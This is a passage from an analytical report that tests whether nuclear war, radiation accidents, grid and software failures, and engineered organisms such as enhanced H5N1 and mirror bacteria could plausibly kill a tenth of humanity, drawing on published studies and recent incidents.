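The assumption that food trade stops has a very large effect. By the team's method, stopping all food trade in 2010, with no war and no soot, would have left 5.2% of people, or about 350 million, without enough food, compared with 255 million in the smallest war. The war figure is lower because people in that scenario eat half the animal feed, which more than makes up for the lost crops. The world then has 13.5% more food calories for people than it had in 2010, but 255 million starve because, without trade, the food doesn't reach the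 countries that need it.

The same is partly true of the larger regional wars. If countries shared food evenly, 5 million tonnes of soot would still leave enough for everyone, even if farmers kept feeding livestock as they do now. With 16 million tonnes, there would be enough if households halved their food waste. With 47 million tonnes, everyone could survive only if people also ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing. Sharing could not feed everyone in the largest war, where the food available for people falls by about 77% even if they eat half the animal feed.

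Assuming a complete halt in trade is pessimistic but not absurd, because governments that expect hunger at home tend to keep their grain. Even a 7% fall in crops would be larger than any in the UN's records, which go back to 1961, and the United States and Russia, both major exporters, would have some of the worst losses.

The study also leaves out factors that would lower or raise the toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and factories might make food from seaweed or microbes. But farmers might also have little fuel or fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. The totals show what could happen under stated conditions and are not forecasts.

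### The dispute over soot

The Rutgers team took its soot amounts from earlier work and placed the soot in the stratosphere at the start of each simulation, without calculating how it would get there. The main scientific dispute is whether burning cities would send that much soot so high.

How long smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain usually washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested. The stratosphere is too dry for rain, so soot there can last for years and spread around the world. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes the soot rise further. Satellites recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, when smoke climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March.

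A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves for the war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). The simulated fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the 5 million in the Rutgers scenario. But the vast majority of the soot stayed below about 12 km, where weather removed it quickly, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

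The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at 9 to 13 km, and found effects similar to those in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore roughly agree on what soot at that height would do, but disagree about the fires. Hess (2020) compares the two in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* and also finds that they differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow.

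The kind of fire affects how high the smoke rises. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of rising air, which draws in wind from all sides and can carry smoke very high. A fire that moves along a front with the wind usually doesn't carry smoke as high. Hiroshima had a firestorm, while the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was less to burn.

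In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, simulated the same 100-weapon war with different amounts of fuel for the fires. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the air and had no effect on the average global climate. With 16 grams, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

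A simple formula shows why fuel has such a large effect:

soot = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel burned per unit of area × share of fuel that turns into soot

Suppose each of 100 fires burns 13 square kilometres, roughly the area that burned in Hiroshima, and 2% of the fuel turns into soot. With 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, or 160 kg per square metre, the fires burn 208 million tonnes of fuel and make about 4.2 million tonnes of soot. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, they make 0.26 million tonnes. More fuel also makes a fire hotter, which sends its smoke higher, so the difference in how much soot reaches the stratosphere is even larger.

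The right value for a modern city is uncertain. The National Academies write that fuel is poorly mapped in urban areas compared with forests, and that past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed.

The Australian fires give a rough check on how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the fires' smoke did, with an uncertainty nearly as large as the estimate itself. Even the central figure is shaky, because their best estimates are 7.5 million tonnes of smoke at the surface and 1.1 million in the stratosphere, which imply 15%. Their higher figure is the average of many simulated ratios, which a few very high ones can raise.

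The Australian smoke also contained little black soot. A model reproduced its rise with a soot content of about 2.5%. Some simulations of nuclear war have instead assumed pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer, so they may overstate the cooling. Still, the fires showed that smoke can lift itself in this way.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for the Arms Control Association, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because threatening a first strike is less credible if even a successful one would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Many of the university scientists hope their work will have that effect on policy. The Livermore result does not fit the pattern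 well, because Livermore is a weapons laboratory and found that heavy fuel loads would cool the planet.

Stauffer and colleagues do not mention the dispute in their entry on nuclear weapons. Alan Robock, a leading member of the Rutgers group, is among the experts they thank for feedback.

### How much the dispute changes the answer

The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models of its own and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It concluded that uncertainty builds up along the whole chain and is especially large for the fires and for how societies would respond. Ross thinks the committee largely avoided judging which studies are more credible. The committee's main proposal is for different teams to run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects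 of nuclear war.

The committee thinks countries in a nuclear war would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the Rutgers table. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the organisation advised researchers at the launch to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

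A straight line between the first two rows of the Rutgers table gives a rough estimate of when a war would meet the 10% threshold. The number of people without food passes 670 million at about 12 million tonnes of soot. The 100-weapon war that Los Alamos and Livermore studied would produce less soot than that, even on the Rutgers figures. The best-known disagreement is therefore about a war that would not meet the threshold on either side's numbers, although a famine affecting 255 million people would be a terrible disaster.

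If soot decreases in proportion to the number of weapons, a war with 2,000 warheads would produce 150 × 2,000/4,400, or about 68 million tonnes. The total would drop below 12 million only if more than four-fifths of this soot never formed or failed to reach the stratosphere. That is possible, because the Los Alamos team found that the vast majority of soot stayed low, and many warheads would hit military targets with little to burn.

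The largest war might meet the threshold even without soot. It would kill about 360 million people directly, and a complete halt in food trade would leave about 350 million without enough food. Together that is 710 million, just over 10% of the population studied. The sum counts some people twice and relies on the same pessimistic assumption about trade, so it only shows that the total could come close to the threshold. Still, the loss of trade is a second way nuclear war could lead to global catastrophe, regardless of how high smoke rises.

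A large nuclear war therefore belongs on the list, with the soot link marked as disputed. A small regional war does not qualify by itself, but it might lead to a larger one.

### Radiation without a nuclear war

The 2023 list has a separate entry for "radiation agents", substances that give off ionising radiation. The entry covers hospital and laboratory accidents, nuclear power plants and the fallout from nuclear explosions.

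Radiation damages a critical system, the human body, by harming cells and raising the risk of cancer. It can also make farmland unusable. Wind and water carry radioactive material a long way, but it does not multiply, and it becomes thinner as it spreads. It also decays, in some cases within days and in others over many centuries. The largest particles, those wider than about a hundredth of a millimetre, mostly fall out of the air within a day. People near the source can receive dangerous doses, while the much larger number far away receive small ones.

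Chernobyl and Fukushima are examples of this. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, because of design flaws, human error and weak safety rules. In 2005 a group of UN agencies projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Other estimates are much higher, and one widely criticised book put the toll at nearly a million.

In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to a nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan. An independent investigation called the disaster human-made, and Avin and colleagues note that the authorities supervising the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Prevention failed badly in both places, but neither accident came near a global catastrophe, and Avin and colleagues describe Fukushima as local in scope.

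Such accidents fall far short of the threshold even on deliberately extreme assumptions. The world has fewer than 450 working power reactors. If every one of them had an accident that killed a million people, which is about the highest figure anyone has proposed for Chernobyl, the total would be at most 450 million deaths, or 5.5% of the world's population. Something would also have to wreck all the reactors at once. If a war or a very long power failure did so, that event would be the main hazard, and the radiation would be one of its effects.

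Land contamination falls even further short. Stauffer and colleagues write that a reactor accident can contaminate thousands of square kilometres. Even 10,000 square kilometres is less than 0.01% of the world's land.

The same note describes both accidents as hazards with "limited escalation potential" when it uses them to illustrate failures of governance. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that radiation agents have "significant escalation potential". The most likely explanation is that respondents had nuclear war in mind. The entry relies heavily on nuclear explosions, which are listed separately.

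Fallout would add to the deaths in a nuclear war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, an older report, fallout is far greater when a weapon explodes at or near the ground, because the fireball sucks up soil and makes it radioactive. The National Academies excluded fallout from their review, so the review doesn't show how many deaths it would add. But an analyst should count those deaths under nuclear war, and radiation agents fail the test without such a war.

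### Signs of a weak chain

The entry on radiation agents describes cancer and contaminated land, then concludes that the hazard could escalate, without naming anything that would spread the harm from one region to the whole world. Harmful algal blooms, one of the note's biological hazards, kill fish and poison people who eat shellfish, but the note also does not explain how they could kill hundreds of millions of people. Wild-caught sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's food calories, by the Rutgers team's count, so even losing all of them would not cause a worldwide famine.

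A chain can also look complete because one of its numbers comes from a different scenario. Stauffer and colleagues write that nuclear winter could cause up to 5 billion deaths from hunger, but do not say what kind of war would cause them. The figure matches the Rutgers result for 4,400 weapons and no food trade. A planner who applied it to a war with 100 weapons would overstate the deaths from famine about twentyfold.

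Using borrowed numbers can also cause errors in the other direction. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using studies of firestorms from small atomic bombs to predict what much larger thermonuclear weapons would do. It also criticises averaging the Los Alamos and Rutgers results, because a full firestorm forms in one model and not in the other. The average would describe a fire that neither team simulated. It is better to calculate the outcome for each kind of fire and state how likely each is.

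A more general objection to testing hazards this way is that it relies on a single causal chain. Sundaram and Mani describe how researchers have moved away from such chains and towards studying how disasters develop in complex networks. One of the older chains they mention runs from nuclear war through firestorms and soot to famine. The objection is fair, and the trade figures support it, since the death toll in the smaller wars depends more on how countries are connected than on the loss of crops.

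An analyst can partly address this by drawing several branching chains for each hazard, as with the route through lost trade, but nobody can draw every chain. So when a hazard fails the test, the accurate entry is "no known route", along with the missing link. For radiation agents, that link is a way for a dangerous dose to reach people worldwide.

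## Applying the test to infrastructure failure, cyberattack and connected devices

The other two technological hazards on the 2023 list are infrastructure disruption and hazards related to the Internet of things. Power grids and computer networks fail every year, and investigators can often reconstruct what happened second by second. This evidence is much better than any available for nuclear winter, but all of it comes from failures that people managed to repair.

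### Two entries that overlap

Both hazards made the list because of their agreement scores, but Stauffer and colleagues also give reasons why each could escalate. They write that daily life and the world economy depend on the internet and communications networks, and that a disruption in one region can cascade into connected systems elsewhere. They include electricity grids and pipelines in the same entry. For the Internet of things, they argue that hospitals, banks, transport and energy companies increasingly rely on billions of connected devices, many with weak security.

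The two entries share several causes, including cyberattack, malware and severe space weather. They mostly describe different points in one chain of events, in which a hijacked device gives attackers a way in and a failed grid is a possible result. An attack that spread through connected devices and blacked out a city would count under both. PreventionWeb's current version of the UN list has no profile for connected devices, so the same attack would come under malware and power outage there.

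### What fails after the electricity

The most detailed account of the cascade is *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study for the German parliament that works through a power cut covering several German states for at least two weeks. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested the first few hours of the sequence it describes. The last column of the table draws on Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025), an early account of that blackout, and on *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people who helped to run Portugal's response.

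| Service | Expected timing in the German study | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones and internet | Fixed lines fail at once; most mobile networks overload within minutes or soon run out of backup power | Both failed widely, and Portugal's emergency number was out of reach for a time |
| Payments | Transfers between banks hold up fairly well | Cash machines failed |
| Fuel | Most filling stations stop at once; car traffic falls sharply after 24 hours | Major Portuguese hospitals were dangerously low on generator fuel after five hours |
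| Water | Most storage and backup power lasts a few hours at most | Pumps failed at several Portuguese hospitals, which stopped dialysis |
| Health care | Marked decline after 24 hours, probable collapse within a week | Most Portuguese hospitals suspended planned operations |
| Food | Few warehouses have backup power for more than two days; shops empty within days | Too short to test |

Fuel is probably the most important link, because most of the backups depend on it. In Portugal the traffic lights failed, the roads jammed, and fuel lorries needed police escorts. The national emergency radio system also failed, so the services organising the response had trouble talking to each other. Each hospital had a contingency plan, but the plans relied on the same roads, phones and fuel suppliers.

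Petermann and colleagues expect very large numbers of people to die or fall ill by the end of the first week, but don't estimate how many. They conclude that medical care could continue only with supplies and staff from outside the affected area. Their scenario falls well short of a global catastrophe because the areas that would send this help still have electricity.

### The Iberian blackout

About 55 million people lost power in April 2025, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, a technical review. An investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that several problems had combined to push the voltage too high (*28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). Excess voltage had never caused a blackout on the European grid before.

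Generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage when the voltage rises too high. Some of the Spanish generators had been holding the voltage down, so each time one of them disconnected, the voltage rose further and others disconnected too. Plants producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected in three steps within 20 seconds. About 15,000 megawatts was then lost in five seconds, equal to 60% of Spain's demand at the time, according to Carbon Brief.

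The grid's automatic defence system cut off customers, which helps when supply falls short of demand. It couldn't help here, because the problem was high voltage, and lines run at a higher voltage when they carry less power. Spain had equipment for lowering the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand, and only about 58% of it was connected at 12:32.

Small generators, including household solar panels, also disconnected as the voltage rose. Nobody had hacked them, but they made the problem worse because many devices reacted the same way at once. An attacker who controlled many connected devices could try to cause the same effect on purpose.

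The cascade did not spread to the rest of Europe, apart from a small area of south-west France. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected four seconds after the third group of plants dropped out. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from the EU energy regulators' agency, credits those same lines and hydropower with helping to restore the supply. Power Peak Digest, a trade site, reports that the Portuguese transmission network was fully running by 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 04:00, after some failed attempts to restart.

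Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared all recorded deaths with the number a statistical model predicted. Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, and many of the dead were women over 84. Portugal had no clear excess. An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths for Spain, though its interval includes zero.

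Over the full week, Spain's excess deaths fall to 72, and that interval also includes zero. Some very frail people may have died a few days early. Spain's main employers' federation put the economic damage at about €1.6 billion, which is modest for an event of this size.

### Software failures and botnets

Unlike a power failure, which can't easily spread beyond its own grid, a software failure can reach every continent in minutes. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the largest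 US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

The harm was limited because most Windows computers didn't run CrowdStrike's software, so fewer than 1% crashed, and those that did were not physically damaged. According to Defence Online (2026), Britain's new risk category of "digital resilience failure" draws on lessons from the incident.

Connected devices have produced very large attacks, but so far with less effect than that accident. In October 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, a network of hijacked home routers, cameras and similar devices, sent 15.7 terabits of traffic per second from more than 500,000 internet addresses to a single address on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft called it the largest such attack yet seen in the cloud and said its filters absorbed the traffic without interrupting customers' services. A successful attack of this kind makes a service unreachable without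 breaking it, and the service usually comes back once someone blocks the traffic.

The outages of November 2026 raised a different possibility, that many systems could fail at about the same time. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, list the main ones:

- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide. Microsoft blamed a server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.
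- On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November, an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down during maintenance.

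The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that these failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. The closest thing to a common factor is the rush to fix security flaws, some of which AI tools had found. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said such a fix had kept the National Security Agency's systems from restarting properly.

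On this evidence, the November outages were a cluster rather than a cascade, because each organisation had its own fault and repaired it within hours or days. The public reaction raises more concern about escalation. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages set off panic buying. Petermann and colleagues consider food retail the weakest part of the food supply in a long blackout because demand jumps. People who expect a shortage can empty the shops before a cascade reaches the food supply.

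### What 820 million deaths would take

Larger versions of these events would still fall far short of the threshold. Spain had between three and four excess deaths per million people during the 2025 blackout. If the whole world had lost power for a day and people had died at the same rate, about 30,000 would have died, and the threshold of 820 million is roughly 27,000 times that. The death rate would be higher in a hard winter or a poorer country, but a catastrophe on this scale would have to kill people in some other way, most obviously through hunger.

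To kill 820 million people, a blackout would also have to reach far more people than any on record. If a tenth of those who lost power died, everyone on earth would have to lose it. If half died, 1.64 billion people would have to lose it. The largest blackout on record, in northern and eastern India in July 2012, hit an area with about 620 million people, and most of them had power again within a day or so. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as "catastrophic", its highest level of impact, but the country's entire population is less than a tenth of 820 million.

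The third requirement is time. Shops empty within days, but a country can live for months on stored grain and outside help if it can distribute them. Official plans assume much shorter outages. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the 2023 edition of the British register allowed up to seven days to restore a failed national grid.

A failure would therefore need to reach as widely as the CrowdStrike update and cause damage that takes months or years to repair. No recorded event has done both. The Iberian blackout and the faulty update each left most of the equipment intact. The usual candidates are a severe solar storm and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon.

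### Solar storms and electromagnetic pulses

A solar storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that connect them. These transformers are often built to order, and a replacement can take a year or more to arrive. In March 1989, a storm left 6 million people in Quebec without power for about nine hours. A stronger storm struck in 1859, before power grids existed.

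Estimates of what a solar storm like the one in 1859 would do today vary widely. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated in 2013 that it could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. British planners expect much milder effects. The NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that the government puts the chance of severe space weather at 5–25% within five years and that such an event could cause "localised power outages" and several weeks of disruption to air travel.

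Much of the disagreement is about how many transformers would be destroyed. In many cases the grid would probably collapse first, which can protect equipment by switching it off. The currents also tend to be strongest at high latitudes, so much of South Asia and Africa would be less exposed. Even the upper figure from Lloyd's, which is for people losing power rather than dying, is only 5% of 820 million.

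A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power equipment across a region. In 2017 two former leaders of a US commission on the subject told Congress that an attack could black out the country indefinitely and kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, concluded in 2019 that a single weapon would probably cause a regional rather than national blackout.

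Neither side is neutral. The commission's leaders had argued for years for more protection of the grid, and the companies would have to pay for some of it. The 90% figure is a judgement about how a society would break down, not the output of a tested model. Even if it were right, it would mean about 306 million deaths, 37% of the threshold. The rest would have to come from attacks on other countries or from the loss of American food exports. Such an attack uses nuclear weapons, so an analyst should count the deaths under nuclear war, as with fallout.

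### The effect on food

Modern farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and machine parts, and industry depends on electricity. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields would fall if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. After the stocks ran out, they would fall by 35–48%. Most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer of these inputs.

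Losses of that size could easily cause more than 820 million deaths. In the Rutgers work on nuclear war, crop losses of up to about half left 2.5 billion people without food if trade stopped. The comparison is loose because the Rutgers scenario also includes damaged fisheries and more than ten years of cooling, whereas after a grid failure, crops would still get normal sunshine and engineers could start rebuilding at once. But without electricity and fuel, it would be much harder to move food to the people who need it, even if there were enough in total.

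The yield estimates are also uncertain because they come from a statistical model of how today's yields vary with fertiliser, machinery and other inputs, and the model has to predict conditions well outside its data. More importantly, Moersdorf and colleagues assume a worldwide loss of infrastructure. Their results support the end of the chain, from lost industry to hunger, but don't explain how the whole world would lose its electricity.

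### A catastrophe in itself or a weakness?

Infrastructure failure could reasonably count as a hazard in its own right. Losing electricity disrupts water, health care and food through known mechanisms, and a worldwide loss lasting more than a year would probably meet the threshold. The cascade is also much the same whatever starts it, so governments can prepare for it without knowing the cause. The UK government does some of its planning this way, preparing for consequences that many risks share.

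But nothing in the record suggests that an ordinary fault could start a failure on that scale. Such a failure would take something like an extreme solar storm, a nuclear attack or a coordinated attack on many grids, and the UN list has separate entries for the first two. On this view, a fragile grid is mainly a vulnerability to other hazards.

Smaller blackouts fit this view. After a typhoon cut the power in Tokyo in 2019, deaths rose by about 11% over three days, according to research that Konstantinoudis and Riou cite. In Spain, where the weather was mild, deaths rose by 2.4%. The storm itself may account for some of the difference, but UNDRR's *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, the UN profile of this hazard, warns that heatwaves and cold spells can worsen the effects of an outage.

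The second view is better for most purposes. It means that a planner should assess grid failure together with each hazard that could cause it or coincide with it, such as a pandemic that keeps repair crews at home or a war that cuts off the supply of transformers, rather than once as a separate item. The plans would differ by hazard, because spare transformers help after a solar storm but do not relieve a shortage of crews.

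The exception is a software fault or cyberattack that physically wrecks equipment on several continents at once. It belongs on the list as a separate hazard because it would not be a side effect of another disaster. For now it should be listed as "no known route", because there is no known way for it to cause damage that is both worldwide and slow to repair. Differences in grids' equipment, software and operators make such damage harder to cause, but it becomes easier as more operators buy the same products.

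Connected devices don't need a separate line. They could be one way of starting such an attack, and they could make an accidental failure worse, as the solar panels did in Spain. But in both cases people would die because they had lost electricity, water or food.

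## Applying the test to engineered organisms

Because a pathogen copies itself as it spreads, a pandemic can do lasting harm worldwide, which no blackout or software fault has done. Stauffer and colleagues include deadly pandemics among their ten hazards, covering both natural pandemics and engineered ones, which start from a pathogen that people have created or modified. They file the whole entry under biological hazards, so a planner who looks only at their four technological hazards will miss engineered pandemics, even though only technology can produce them.

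The note is inconsistent about engineered organisms. Its paragraph on technological origins leaves out biotechnology, but its example of poor governance of technological hazards is a 2011 controversy over engineered bird flu. It also uses engineered pandemics as its example of an emerging hazard. The first edition of the UN list had a similar overlap, with infectious diseases under biology and a cluster for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards under technology.

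Stauffer and colleagues consider engineered pandemics less likely than natural ones but possibly worse, because the pathogen might spread faster, cause more severe disease or resist existing treatments. They give no separate agreement score for engineered pandemics, so the survey doesn't show how many experts shared this view.

### Agent, origin or intent

The same strain of influenza could reach people from a poultry farm, through a laboratory accident or in an attack. A different part of government takes the main role depending on whether the outbreak is classified as natural, accidental or deliberate.

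| Basis | Question | Office or budget it points to | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Which organism is it? | Health and agriculture ministries, which pay for surveillance, vaccines and treatment | The laboratory where the outbreak started |
| Origin | Did it come from nature or a laboratory? | Research funders and laboratory regulators | Laboratories that the funder or regulator does not cover |
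| Intent | Was it an accident or an attack? | Laboratory safety staff for an accident; police, intelligence and defence for an attack | The response that both cases need |

The United States uses all three. Its health and agriculture departments run the Federal Select Agent Program, which classifies by agent and regulates laboratories that hold any organism on an official list. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is instead based on what an experiment could produce, and it assigns much of the work to the agencies that fund research. It also distinguishes biosafety, which reduces the risk of unintentional release, from biosecurity, which guards against theft, misuse and deliberate release.

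Intent is a poor basis for first classifying an outbreak, because officials may not learn for years whether someone caused it on purpose, and patients need the same care either way. Intent matters more for prevention, because better protective equipment can prevent an accident but won't stop an employee who wants to steal a sample.

The simplest solution for a national list is to keep one entry for engineered pandemics, record all three properties in it, and show it in both the biological and technological sections. The health ministry can then plan the response while research funders and security agencies work on prevention.

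### Could an engineered pandemic kill a tenth of humanity?

By the three questions from Avin and colleagues, an engineered pandemic has a more complete chain to global catastrophe than a reactor accident or a blackout. The first critical system to fail is the human body. Health care may fail next when too many people fall ill at once, and absences among sick or frightened workers may disrupt food and electricity supplies.

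The pathogen is a replicator, and air travel can carry it around the world before anyone notices. COVID-19 had reached 114 countries by 11 March 2020, ten weeks after China first reported it.

Prevention fails first when a laboratory has an accident or nobody stops an attacker, and it can fail again if vaccines arrive too late. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, but only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

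The size of the death toll is the hardest part to establish. A simple formula gives the share of humanity that dies:

share who die = share infected × share of infected people who die

If half the world caught the disease, it would have to kill 20% of those infected to reach the 10% threshold. COVID-19 infected much of humanity but killed well under 1% of those infected. Ebola killed about 40% of known cases in the West African outbreak of 2014–2016, but the outbreak stayed mostly within three countries.

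Many biologists expect some trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how easily it spreads, because people who are quickly killed or immobilised have less time to infect others. People also avoid contact when a disease frightens them. These effects limit spread but don't always stop it. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still persisted for centuries. Pathogens sometimes evolve to become milder, but the first deadly waves can be over before that happens.

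No engineered pathogen is known to have caused a pandemic. The closest case is the 1977 influenza, which killed roughly 700,000 people. Many virologists trace it to a laboratory or a vaccine trial, but the strain was an old natural one. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. If it did, a laboratory accident has already caused a pandemic, though one far below the threshold.

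This record is only weakly reassuring because scientists have been able to modify pathogens for just a few decades. Natural plagues such as the Black Death show that an infectious disease can reach the threshold, and scientists understand well how one would spread. The uncertain link is whether anyone could and would make a pathogen that is deadly and contagious enough. Engineered pandemics belong on the list, with that link marked as uncertain.

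### The H5N1 experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, independently made strains that spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an accident, or someone copying the work, could start one.

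The US National Institutes of Health had funded both groups, but the government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed the results only after the scientists had written them up. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out details that would help others repeat the experiments. Flu researchers paused such work from January 2012 to January 2013. In March 2012 the board accepted revised versions of both papers, which the journals published in full that year.

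The Dutch government treated publication as an export of sensitive technology and required the Dutch group to get a licence before sending its final influenza paper to an American journal. The application went to an office that normally deals with weapons-related goods.

The funder approved the projects before the work began and could have asked for a full review of the risks then. Once the results existed, officials could only argue about who should read them. Stauffer and colleagues use the case to show that technology moves faster than governance, but that only partly explains what happened.

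In 2012 the US government introduced a review policy for research on a short list of dangerous agents, and it revised its rules in 2014, 2017 and 2024. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the 2026 policy, which replaces these rules, starts from the possible consequences of the research instead of the limited list of pathogens the older rules relied on.

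Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of several ways and could have serious consequences for society. A new independent body must review borderline projects before they can receive money, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, so the policy covers disasters far smaller than a global catastrophe. This is sensible because nobody can reliably predict before an experiment how large an outbreak would be.

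The policy has two large gaps. It controls only federal funding, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would require new legislation. It also doesn't restrict most purely computational work, although a White House group will monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the restrictions could also leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Supporters of the H5N1 work made much the same argument in 2011.

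### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Its proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. No one has made one, and it could not evolve from existing life.

Thirty-eight scientists working in nine countries warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. They published a 299-page technical report with the article. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), an article in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine.

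The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) sets out the main concern. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, settle in soil or water, and damage the food supply.

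This chain threatens more critical systems than a human pandemic does and is harder to interrupt. Few existing antibiotics would be likely to work, and WHO thinks that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible, even if new medicines could protect people. This difficulty could keep mirror bacteria off the UN list, which covers only hazards that people can act against.

The warning does not apply to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Researchers already study them as possible medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly.

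### Objections to the warning

Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the most detailed case that mirror organisms are too remote to justify limits on basic research (Zhu, 2025). His group spent nearly four years making a single fragment of a mirror protein. Since 2016 it has also been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, and is still years from success. A living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components working together, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from such parts.

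His evidence supports the common estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away, but it bears less on how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be if someone made one.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, questions that danger directly. He argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and would not survive well. One reason might be that many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. But Ireland reports that some nutrients have no handedness, and that experts expect these would be enough for mirror bacteria to grow. One of the technical report's authors adds, in a comment on the paper-annotation website Hypothesis, that freedom from predators could outweigh slower growth.

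The immune system might also detect mirror bacteria better than the warning implies. Zhu points out that the sugar chains on cells, which help immune systems recognise invaders, vary more in handedness than proteins or DNA. Ireland finds the evidence on immune evasion even weaker than the evidence on antibiotics, which comes from computer simulations.

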